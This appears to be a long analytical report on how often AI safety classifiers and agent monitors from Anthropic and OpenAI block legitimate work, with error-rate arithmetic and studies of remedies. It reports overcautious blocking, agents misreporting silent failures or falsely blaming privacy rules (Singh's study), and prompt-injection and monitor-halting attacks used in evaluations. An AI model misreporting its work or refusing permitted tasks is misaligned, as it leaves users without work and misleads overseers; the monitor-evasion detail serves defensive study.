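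The page names no author. The ranges are wide because each subject has only 15 questions, and the author took the first 15 in each subject rather than a random sample. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which the page presents as a surprise, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. The test covered one configuration at one time, apparently in June, and Anthropic has since changed both the biology and the cyber classifiers.

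Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, so the classifier was largely following its policy when it made the blocks that the page calls a "mis-fire". A student asking about giraffes still got no answer from Fable 5, which is a false positive by the definition used here. The results therefore show how broad the policy was but give little evidence of how accurately the classifier applied it. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and a test with fewer of those would have produced an overall rate lower than 36%.

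Companies that benchmark models got very different numbers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work. Most of these were science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

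The cybersecurity result seems to contradict the 0 of 15 in the multiple-choice test. The multiple-choice questions probably passed the safeguards because they test textbook knowledge, while Vals AI may have asked for practical work.

A third test used tasks closer to what coding agents do. Endor Labs, a security company, ran Fable 5 in Claude Code on a benchmark that asks an agent to fix real vulnerabilities without breaking the software. According to a short news summary, WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model attempted all 200 tasks without a safety refusal. If so, the true refusal rate on similar tasks was probably below 2%. That fits Anthropic's policy, which allows fixing known flaws. But a switch to Opus 4.8 might not have counted as a refusal, and the test took place before the July classifier made flags on coding work more common.

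### What users reported

Complaints are better evidence of which kinds of work the safeguards interrupt than of how often they interrupt it. After the July redeployment, it-daily's *False Positives* described reports from developers who write low-level code in C, C++ and Rust or work with Windows programming interfaces. Fable 5 blocked requests or switched to the older model when a prompt or a project file contained words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". In some cases, a request to find unused code also triggered the switch.

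Two of those words are common in programming. In Rust, the keyword "unsafe" marks code in which the compiler can't rule out certain memory errors. A hook is code that runs when a particular event happens. If the words alone set off the classifier, an agent could trigger it just by opening a file that contains them. The reports don't show that the words alone are enough, because low-level code resembles exploit code in other ways too, and nobody seems to have removed the words and tried again.

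According to paddo, a rerun by the benchmark BridgeBench found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that the model itself hadn't changed, although some users had concluded in July that Anthropic had made it worse. The system card for Fable 5 also suggests that the classifiers cause most blocks, because Anthropic reports there that the model itself very rarely refuses benign prompts on sensitive subjects.

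People who have been blocked are more likely to post than people who haven't, so the number of complaints can't be used to calculate how often legitimate work was blocked. There is some evidence that the blocks affected what customers did. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. That is one supplier's impression, and his business benefits when customers use several models.

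### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI has published error rates for one of its cyber monitors, but it doesn't seem to have published how much of its traffic the monitor affects. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for Fable 5's classifiers in ordinary use.

OpenAI introduced the monitor in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two stages that cover prompts, tool calls and outputs. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then classifies it as low-risk, high-risk or harmful. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track each account's risk over time.

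OpenAI tested the reasoning model on difficult examples labelled by cybersecurity experts. It caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful user prompts with a precision of 37.1%, so about 63% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms. For the monitored model's responses, it caught 88.8% with a precision of 24.1%, so about 76% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, and that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use by accident.

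These figures aren't enough to calculate the false positive rate, which also depends on how many of the test items were harmful. If a test had 1,000 user prompts and 200 were harmful, the monitor would catch about 156 of them. A precision of 37.1% would then mean about 264 false alarms among the 800 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 33%. If only 50 were harmful, the same recall and precision would mean about 66 false alarms among 950 harmless prompts, or 7%.

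They also don't give the precision in everyday use. OpenAI built the test from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and from borderline cases between low and high risk. Ordinary requests are easier to classify, which should raise precision, but harmful requests are also much rarer in everyday use, which should lower it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the same day, warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while the company calibrated its classifiers. Neither document reports how many requests were rerouted or estimates how many of those were legitimate.

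According to an OpenAI help page, a GPT-5.6 user whose request is flagged may see a message that it needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI offers a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't use these checks. OpenAI says a notice doesn't by itself mean the user has broken its rules.

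If OpenAI's systems detect many potentially risky cyber or biology requests from one account, they may also temporarily check every request from that account to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever its subject. A developer who spends the morning on a security audit could find that an unrelated spreadsheet job runs slowly in the afternoon. Because a count of delayed requests would include jobs like this, which contain nothing suspicious, it wouldn't show how often the monitor wrongly flags text. OpenAI gives no figures on how often either kind of check happens.

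### Why the published rates can't be ranked

In June 2026, the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of Anthropic's sessions, on about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks, on 36% of the multiple-choice questions, and on nearly 100% of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. These figures could all be correct, because each is a share of something different. For the same reason, a difference between two companies' figures doesn't necessarily mean that their safeguards differ.

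Sessions and requests are particularly easy to confuse. If each request has the same independent chance p of causing a fallback, the chance of at least one fallback in a session of n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of sessions with 20 requests had a fallback, and flags were independent, each request would have about a 0.26% chance of causing one. An agent session with 200 requests would then have about a 40% chance of at least one fallback. Real flags aren't independent, because the same sentence can set off the classifier at every step, so 40% is probably too high for many long sessions. But a session figure based mostly on short chats could still be far too low for agents.

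A fallback rate also mixes correct blocks with false ones. Two models might each fall back in 4% of sessions, one mostly for people trying to write malware and the other mostly for students and people fixing bugs. In an extreme case, paddo reports that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in one of Anthropic's own security tests. That is not a 95% false positive rate, because the test consisted of attacks on coding agents.

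After a flag, Anthropic may switch models, while OpenAI may delay an answer and then release it. Whether a delayed answer counts as stopped work depends on the job.

A fair comparison would require each company to draw a random sample of ordinary requests and have them labeled by the same published standard, by people who don't know what the classifier decided. Each company could then report the share of harmless requests that it blocked, rerouted or delayed, with separate figures for agent sessions and for fields such as security and biology. Anthropic may already have the data for this, since it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and says one reason is to identify and reduce false positives.

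### The position in December 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and that Mythos is available to organisations that pass verification. No fallback rate or false positive rate seems to be public for ordinary use of either Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The reductions Anthropic announced in September apply to Fable 5.1 and may not hold for Fable 5.2.

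The rules for what safeguards block are clearer than the rates at which they stop legitimate work, and the rules have become looser for some of the work that coding agents do. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed general users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. The subagent's audit in the web-shop job should have a better chance of passing now. It might still be blocked, because the orchestrator also asked for the input an attacker would send, and a classifier could treat that as a request for an exploit.

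The stricter biology rules now also apply to Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no fallback for biology questions, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use requests in areas such as virology to Opus 5. A team that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could start to see fallbacks on prompts that used to pass.

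A team can estimate its own false alarm rate better from its logs than from any of these figures. If 300 typical requests from separate jobs produce no flags, the true rate for that kind of work is probably below about 1%. Three hundred requests from one long session would be much weaker evidence because they share most of their text.

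## What does a false alarm cost a long automated job?

A long job gives a monitor many chances to make a mistake. As with the earlier formula for fallbacks in a session, if the false positive rate is f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n benign checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In Anthropic's own test, Claude Code's permission classifier blocked 0.4% of benign calls. At that rate, a job with 100 checks has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and a job with 500 checks has about an 87% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over 500 checks, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, or 40 times lower.

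Checks add up across agents, so an orchestrator with ten subagents that need 50 checks each also reaches 500. If Anthropic's test included calls that skip the classifier, the false alarm rate per check could be closer to 0.8%, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks to 55%.

### Are the errors independent?

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent of each other. Liu's study of injection detectors allows a rough test of this, because it gives false alarm rates both per output and per task. AgentDojo's 97 tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each, and PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs. If its errors were independent, it would have flagged at least one output in about 71% of tasks, but it did so in 59.8%.

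The table compares the formula's predictions with the observed task rates for three detectors. On τ-bench, the average was about 2.3 outputs per task.

| Detector | AgentDojo, predicted | AgentDojo, observed | τ-bench, predicted | τ-bench, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 71% | 60% | 23% | 21% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 71% | 69% | 92% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 74% | 54% | 11% | 9% |

The prediction is too high in all six cases, partly because tasks differ in length. If one task has a single output and another has six, the average is still 3.5. At PIGuard's rate, the short task has a 29.5% chance of being flagged and the long one has an 88% chance, for an average of 59%. Unequal lengths could explain the whole gap between PIGuard's predicted and actual results on AgentDojo, even if its errors were independent.

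Errors probably also cluster. If a task reads three emails in a format that confuses the detector, the detector will tend to flag all three or none. Liu's published rates don't separate the two effects, but the code is public, so someone could repeat the calculation with each task's actual number of outputs. With only 97 tasks, chance also affects the rates. Liu's 95% range for PIGuard's task rate on AgentDojo is 51% to 70%.

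When false alarms cluster, fewer jobs have any, but those that do have more of them. Suppose the permission classifier's false alarms came in runs of five while the overall rate stayed at 0.4%. A job with 500 checks would still have two false alarms on average, but its chance of having any would fall from 87% to 33%. The jobs that had any would average about six each.

### How many flags are correct?

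If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 benign ones. That rate is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies between users. With 83% detection (based on Anthropic's 17% miss rate) and a 0.4% false positive rate, the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions and about 4,000 benign ones. Its precision would be about 2%, or one correct block in 49.

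The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are assumed to be. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, and one block in six was correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, about one action in 210 would have to be dangerous.

This monitor can still be worth having at 2% precision, because it stops 83 of 100 dangerous actions. But nearly all the actions it blocks are legitimate, so how much trouble it causes depends largely on how the software handles a flag. If every flag goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer will read about 48 false alarms for each real problem and may well stop reading carefully.

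### When a content classifier refuses a request

When a request is refused, Anthropic's API returns HTTP 200, the status code for success. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the content is an empty list. A refused item in a batch also has the result type "succeeded". Software may therefore pass on the empty answer. If this happened to the security audit in the web-shop job, the orchestrator might treat the code as having no problems.

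*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested how agents react to silent failures of this general kind. The agents had 12 business tools, such as a customer profile lookup, and received 30 routine requests. Every tool reported success but returned something unusable, such as an empty list, a blank field or an unexplained error code. Of 396 valid responses, 57% presented the failure as a real result, and 43% told the user something had gone wrong.

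The 57% figure overstates how careless the agents were, because Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as a fabrication, and that is a natural way to read an empty list. The models were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3). But an agent that read an empty list this way would be wrong if a classifier had emptied it.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that retrying rarely helps because the refused content is still in the context. Errors also cluster for this reason.

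The usual remedy is to fall back to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, automatic switching is on by default in its apps and in Claude Code, but API customers have to set it up. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each type of refusal or choose up to three models themselves. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns the refusal. A company running hundreds of agents with the same system prompt could run into this if one phrase in the prompt triggered refusals in many of them at once.

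The fallback model gets the visible conversation but normally not the first model's thinking. Anthropic says only Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks, so the API drops them for any other model. If Fable 5.1 wrote its plan only in its thinking, the weaker fallback model has to work it out again.

### An hour on the weaker model

After a fallback, Anthropic's API records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and its purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably refuse.

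One false alarm can therefore affect much more than one step. Suppose each request has an independent 0.26% chance of a fallback, the figure worked out earlier from an assumed session length, and a job with 200 requests finishes within the hour. With sticky routing, the weaker model would answer about 22% of requests on average, compared with 0.26% without it, because an early flag affects every later step.

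That calculation overstates the harm if the text that caused the flag stays in the context, because the stronger model would probably have refused the later requests anyway. Sticky routing does the most damage when the flag was a one-off, for example on a borderline answer that the classifier would have passed on a second attempt. After the hour, the API may try the stronger model again, and another refusal is likely if the same text is still there. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

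Sticky routing also makes fallbacks easy to undercount. The API marks the point in a response where it switches from one model to another, but later responses that come directly from the fallback model are not marked. If a job falls back at step 10 and the weaker model also handles the next 50 steps, a program that counts the marks will find one affected response instead of 51. Anthropic tells developers to use the per-model usage record instead.

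In a job with several agents, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model, according to Bricken and colleagues. In the web-shop job, the orchestrator could stay on Fable while Opus did the audit. Unless the software passes on which model answered, the orchestrator may rely on the audit more than it should. Subagents also need their own fallback settings, because the API doesn't carry the orchestrator's setting over to model calls that a tool makes. Without those settings, the subagents will return refusals instead of switching models.

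A false alarm usually costs little money directly. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for refusals that came before any output, and it still charges nothing for such refusals in cybersecurity. If the classifier cuts off an answer midway, the customer pays for the input and the output already written.

Switching models could cost more because of caching. The API stores a processed copy of the conversation, and reading it costs 10% of the normal input price. A new model has no copy, and writing one costs 125% or 200% of the normal price, so the first request after a switch would cost at least 12.5 times as much for the same text. Anthropic gives customers a credit that covers the difference, and applies it automatically in its own fallback tools. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the credit, and refusals in batches or from Claude Haiku 5.5 don't qualify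 for it.

### When a subagent fails

A subagent's failure can also mislead the orchestrator, the agent that started it. According to Anthropic's error guide, older versions of Claude Code returned the text of an API error to the orchestrator as if it were the subagent's result. Since version 2.1.199, the orchestrator receives a message that the subagent stopped early because of an error. If a rate limit, overload or server error interrupts a subagent that has already written some text, the orchestrator may get that text, marked as incomplete. A classifier's refusal counts as a successful response, so these protections may not cover it.

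One monitor can also block another. Claude Code's permission classifier has to read part of the conversation to judge an action, and a separate safety check on the API sometimes blocks that request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action but tells the agent that the action hasn't been judged unsafe. Anthropic warns that retrying won't help, because the same content will trigger the check again.

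The agent can still read files and edit the project, since those actions skip the classifier, but it can't do anything that needs approval. In the web-shop job, an agent that had read a detailed description of an exploit might be able to repair the code but not run the tests. A user who is present can switch modes and approve the action by hand. In an unattended run, a subagent working in the background may get an abort error.

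### When a permission classifier blocks an action

An ordinary block is less disruptive because the agent continues the job and looks for a safer path, an approach Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. Anthropic says a false positive therefore results in "a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another way.

Anthropic gives no count to support this, and OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests the loss is often greater. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex stopped to ask the user after three of its seven denials. If a false alarm makes it stop at midnight in a job meant to run until morning, the rest of the night's work doesn't get done. These figures don't separate mistaken denials from correct ones, so recovery after a false alarm could be easier or harder than they suggest.

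A retry can also change the result. After a denial, OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only if it has a materially safer alternative. If the reviewer wrongly denied a security scan, an agent following this rule might read through the code instead and deliver a weaker audit. The log would list one denial and a completed job, with no sign that the audit was weaker.

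Anthropic introduced Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row or twenty in total to catch a hijacked or overeager agent that keeps trying to do something the user doesn't want. Independent false alarms would almost never trigger the limit of three. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular checks in a row all raise false alarms is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. Over a job with 500 checks, the chance of getting three false alarms in a row is about one in 31,000.

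In practice, false alarms are more likely to repeat. An agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, as Claude did in AmPermBench when it retried service restarts one at a time. If the classifier blocked the first attempt because it had no information showing that a server belonged to the user's company, it will probably block the next one too. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

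Even modest repetition of false blocks makes a job much more likely to hit the limit. Suppose each false block has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. Runs of false blocks would then last two blocks on average, so a run would have to start at about 0.2% of checks to keep the overall rate at 0.4%. A quarter of runs would reach three blocks. Over 500 checks, the chance of hitting the limit would be about 22% instead of one in 31,000.

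The count toward the limit of twenty, by contrast, builds up over the whole session. At a rate of 0.4% per check, independent false alarms alone would reach the limit after about 5,000 checks on average. Few sessions with a person present will last that long, but those of agents that run for days might.

Codex has a similar limit of three denials in a row, but its other limit is ten denials within the last 50 reviews. Occasional false alarms spread over a very long job won't trigger the second limit, because old denials drop out of the count. When Codex reaches either limit, it aborts the current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks it and may deny it again.

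### When nobody is there to ask

An unattended run has nobody to approve a blocked action. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code ended the process when such a run reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude now keeps working.

Ending the process can throw away hours of work over three related mistakes, but the failure is obvious. If the agent keeps going instead, it may finish most of the job but leave out the part it couldn't get approved, and the developer might not notice the gap until later. Which is worse depends on the job. A report missing one chart is still useful, but a database migration that skipped its backup step could be dangerous.

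In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks actions, and Claude Code denies any action for which the server returns no verdict. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, an unattended run still ends with an error.

Attackers can also halt an agent by provoking false alarms from its monitor or, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target*, by making the monitor take far too long to decide.

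### Effects on a whole account

Each false alarm described so far affected only the job in which it occurred, but under OpenAI's safeguards, false alarms in one job can also affect others. An account with many requests that look risky may temporarily face extra checks on all its requests. According to OpenAI's help page, these checks can apply across Codex and ChatGPT, so an agent's work in one product may slow down a person's work in the other. The period of extra checks has no fixed length, and new activity that looks risky can extend it.

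OpenAI doesn't give a typical delay. If each check added ten seconds, a job with 200 requests in sequence would take about 33 minutes longer.

A rule based on the number of flagged requests is more likely to penalize automated work. If a monitor wrongly flags one request in 1,000, a developer who types 50 requests a day will get a false flag about every 20 days. A service whose agents send 10,000 requests a day will get about ten a day, even though its requests are no more dangerous. OpenAI may account for this by also looking at the share of requests flagged, but it doesn't publish its thresholds.

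The suspensions for suspicious cybersecurity traffic mentioned earlier can apply to a whole organisation, which also stops agents whose requests nobody had flagged. If the customer labels its end users, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. During a suspension, OpenAI's API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI refers to a seven-day period, and a customer who thinks the limit is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

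Seven days is a long time for a company whose product depends on the model. But an explicit error code is much harder to overlook than a refusal that looks like success. OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure.

### Failures that look like safety blocks

Singh's study focused on how agents sometimes blame a safety rule for an unrelated failure. When a tool returned nothing useful, the agent occasionally told the user, falsely, that privacy or security rules prevented it from answering.

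With a neutral system prompt, this happened once in 396 valid responses (0.25%). When Singh repeated the test with a prompt that told the agent to prioritise privacy and security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information, the rate rose to 15 in 380 (3.95%). Asked for a patient's allergy history, for example, an agent blamed "privacy and security protocols" when the tool had returned no usable data. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, the rest involved contracts, user profiles and staff records, and none involved stock levels or account balances.

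The increase is too large to be chance, but the wording of the second prompt makes it harder to interpret. An agent just told not to share confidential information has some reason to think it shouldn't share medical records. Its explanation was still wrong, because the tool had failed and there was no record to withhold. A language model sorted the responses into categories, and a person who checked the 16 cases without seeing its labels agreed on 15.

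Users who get such a reply will probably report it as an overcautious safeguard, so counting complaints or searching for words like "not authorised" will overstate the number of false alarms. Singh proposes flagging cases in which a tool returns nothing and the agent's reply mentions a policy. Under the neutral prompt, this method flagged none of the other 395 responses, but it missed the one real case because the agent had used different words.

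Claude Code's logs contain other denials that aren't judgements about safety. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance. It also denies an action if the permission classifier is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer. A team that counts every denial as a decision by the classifier will overestimate how many actions the classifier denied.

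Silent refusals make the count of false alarms too low. If a content classifier wrongly stops a subagent and the orchestrator reports that the subagent found nothing, nobody will record a false alarm. A reliable count has to come from the stop reason and the denial message in the logs, because the agent can blame a monitor for an unrelated failure or fail to notice that a monitor stopped the work.

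## What lowers false alarms without missing more misuse?

To show that a change lowers false alarms without missing more misuse, researchers have to measure both errors before and after it, on the same kind of work, since even switching the monitor off would eliminate false alarms. Few published results include both measurements. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, which does, a complete scope statement in each request reduced both wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals in three coding agents. Anthropic also measured both errors when it added a second stage to its permission classifier, and found fewer false alarms but more misses.

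### Redrawing the boundary

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology requests since launch. Anthropic trains the classifier using written rules about what to block and allow, which it calls a constitution. It rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

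Anthropic expected the biggest change on everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and on school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic used captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why such work is hard to classify. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The 85% drop covers all fallbacks, including correct blocks, so false positives may have fallen by a different percentage. Suppose 1,000 requests fell back before the update, of which 950 were benign and 50 were correctly blocked. After an 85% cut, 150 fall back. If the classifier still catches all 50, it blocks 100 benign requests, or 89% fewer. If it catches only 25, it blocks 125 benign requests, or 87% fewer. Fallbacks total 150 in both cases, so we can't tell from the 85% figure whether the classifier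 misses more misuse than before.

False alarms fell a lot, provided people asked about the same things before and after. Even if only 500 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were false alarms, at most 150 false alarms could remain, a drop of at least 70%.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. It also gives no results for jailbreaks, although protection against them was one of its reasons for the wide safety margin. A classifier that simply blocked less would let through some disguised requests that the old margin stopped, while one that had become better at telling benign requests from dangerous ones might not. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and improved the classifier, but it hasn't published figures showing how much each change contributed.

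### Giving the monitor more context

Some false alarms happen because the monitor lacks a fact, such as whether a repository is public. Pushing company code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic had Claude Code's permission classifier check whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. The classifier now also gets the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. New rules distinguish secrets from other confidential information and set out where each may go.

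Anthropic made these changes after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, covering data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. It then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

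The classifier now catches about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, and misses about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out attacks are the better test, because Anthropic had seen the others while making the changes. If the classifier had also originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, it would now miss about 8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

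Anthropic reports no false positive rate from before or after the changes. Apollo's results cover only attacks, so a classifier that only became stricter would also have scored better. The 2% of cases caught before the changes but missed afterward are weak evidence that the changes did more than make the classifier stricter, since strictness alone shouldn't cause new misses. But verdicts vary from run to run, which could explain a loss that small.

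Yang and colleagues' test with nine models is better evidence that context helps. Adding tool outputs and facts about each target reduced wrongful blocks and left misses about the same. Narrow facts such as "this repository is private" should also give an attacker less room to plant instructions than full tool outputs.

### Splitting the judgement among several checks

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for systems with several agents. The monitor replaces the general question of whether something is unsafe with several narrower questions.

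Their example is an orchestrator that asks one agent to look up department statistics in a database and another to email a summary. An instruction planted in a database record tries to get private records sent to an outsider. MAS-Guard can intervene at three points:

- A language model checks the database result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Similar checks look for injections in the user's messages and for sensitive actions that the user didn't ask for.
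- Ordinary code checks whether each message follows a permitted route and has an accepted format. It would reject a message that the database agent sent straight to the email service.
- A language model compares the content of each message with a "charter" for the agent concerned. The application's owner writes the charter, which describes the agent's role, the topics and content it may handle, and the features it may use.

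Each check runs only on the kinds of event it is meant for. The owner decides whether a violation leads to a block, a request for the user's confirmation, or feedback that lets the agent correct itself. If checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies.

The charter supplies some of the context that delegation removes. In the web-shop job, the audit subagent's charter could state that the subagent looks for vulnerabilities in the shop's own code, and a request for exploitable flaws would then fit its role. This would help only with the owner's monitor, because the model provider's content classifier would still apply the provider's rules.

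Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three different models as the agents. Attacks succeeded 27% to 31% of the time without a monitor and 4% to 9% with MAS-Guard. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the checks on individual agents reduced attack success from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding the charter checks on message content reduced it to 5.1%. In one case, the individual checks allowed a request that had grown from a quiz for one student to the records of every student, but the charter check blocked it.

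The study measures how many benign tasks the agents completed, rather than how often the monitor raised a false alarm. MAS-Guard passed if agents using it had a completion rate no lower than the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for agents without a monitor. It passed overall with all three models. Four of the other defenses, including ToolSafe, made attacks succeed less often, but agents using them often completed fewer benign tasks.

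The six benchmarks have 1,850 benign cases. If unmonitored agents completed 80% of them, the confidence interval would extend down to about 78%, so a monitor could ruin about one job in 50 and still pass. On the smallest benchmark, which has 99 benign cases, a monitor could lower the completion rate by about eight percentage points and still pass. The measure also doesn't count false alarms from which the agent recovered.

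The charters in the test may have been unusually good. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks, so they described the work closely. A company whose agents do more varied work would find it harder to list everything legitimate. Kachuee and colleagues warn that overly restrictive policies can suppress legitimate tasks. They also haven't released the exact prompts for their checks, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

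### Correcting a plan instead of blocking it

When a monitor correctly finds something dangerous in a task, stopping the whole task can also block legitimate work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve the legitimate part with a system called TRIAD, described in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*.

Before each action, a monitor reads the user's task, the history so far, the agent's plan and the available tools, then makes one of three decisions. "Proceed" lets the action run, and "refuse" ends the task. "Update" sends the agent a written explanation of the problem and asks for a new plan, which the monitor then checks. The agent gets up to three attempts. In the web-shop job, if planted text in the release notes had led the agent to plan to upload passwords, the monitor could tell it to drop that step and continue with the installation.

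Sun and colleagues trained the monitor, a version of the small model Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,288 recorded agent sessions. They labelled ordinary sessions "proceed", hijacked ones "update" and those with a harmful request "refuse". GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations.

On tasks with a planted or inserted attack, TRIAD reduced the average attack success rate across four agents from 74% to 10%. The share of tasks in which the agent finished the user's original job rose from 28% to 69%. False alarms, however, have to be measured on tasks without any attack, and Sun and colleagues report two sets of those.

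On the first set, 51 ordinary tasks, agents with TRIAD did nearly as well as agents without it. TRIAD caused many false alarms on the second set, which came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones on similar subjects. The harm score in the table measures how much of the harmful tasks an agent completed, from 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Harmless tasks refused, without → with TRIAD | Harm score, without → with TRIAD |
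|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.1% → 17.0% | 77.0 → 9.9 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 1.1% → 19.3% | 36.9 → 13.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0% → 12.5% | 55.7 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% → 13.6% | 21.7 → 13.7 |

GPT-5.1 was already the most cautious of the four models, so it had the least room to improve. Its harm score fell by 8 points, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points.

TRIAD raises fewer false alarms than a stricter monitor, but it also misses more misuse. Sun and colleagues compared it with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B in the same role. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, training reduced the agent's refusals of harmless AgentHarm tasks from 37% to 17%, but raised its harm score from 3.9 to 9.9. In the attack tests, training raised the average attack success rate from about 5% to 10%, and the share of original tasks completed from 26% to 69%. Many companies would accept that trade-off.

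Letting the untrained monitor reason before its verdict made it more cautious, raising refusals of harmless tasks from 37% to 43%. But in Claude Code, the reasoning stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms, perhaps because the first stage is so strict that it makes many easily corrected mistakes.

TRIAD also added about five seconds per step on average with Qwen3-32B as the agent, or about 17 minutes over a 200-step job.

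### Knowing who is asking

All of these remedies try to get more information from the text or its context, but even a perfect reading of some requests wouldn't show whether the user means harm. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the software or attack it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore verify some customers and loosen the safeguards for them.

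In August 2026, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for security work. At the time, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the system-level cyber monitor from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less.

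OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The model itself refused nearly all of these requests, so removing the monitor made almost no difference. Blue may help much more with its intended uses, such as incident response, but OpenAI gives no figure for those.

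The 95% figure also doesn't show that false alarms fell without more misuse. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that gets around macOS password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Whether refusing it is a false alarm depends on whether the user is an authorised tester or a thief. Verification makes it more likely that the user is a tester, but an approved user could still abuse the access, or someone could steal the account. OpenAI requires individual users to have a hardware security key and says it monitors approved accounts, but it doesn't report how often approved users misuse the models.

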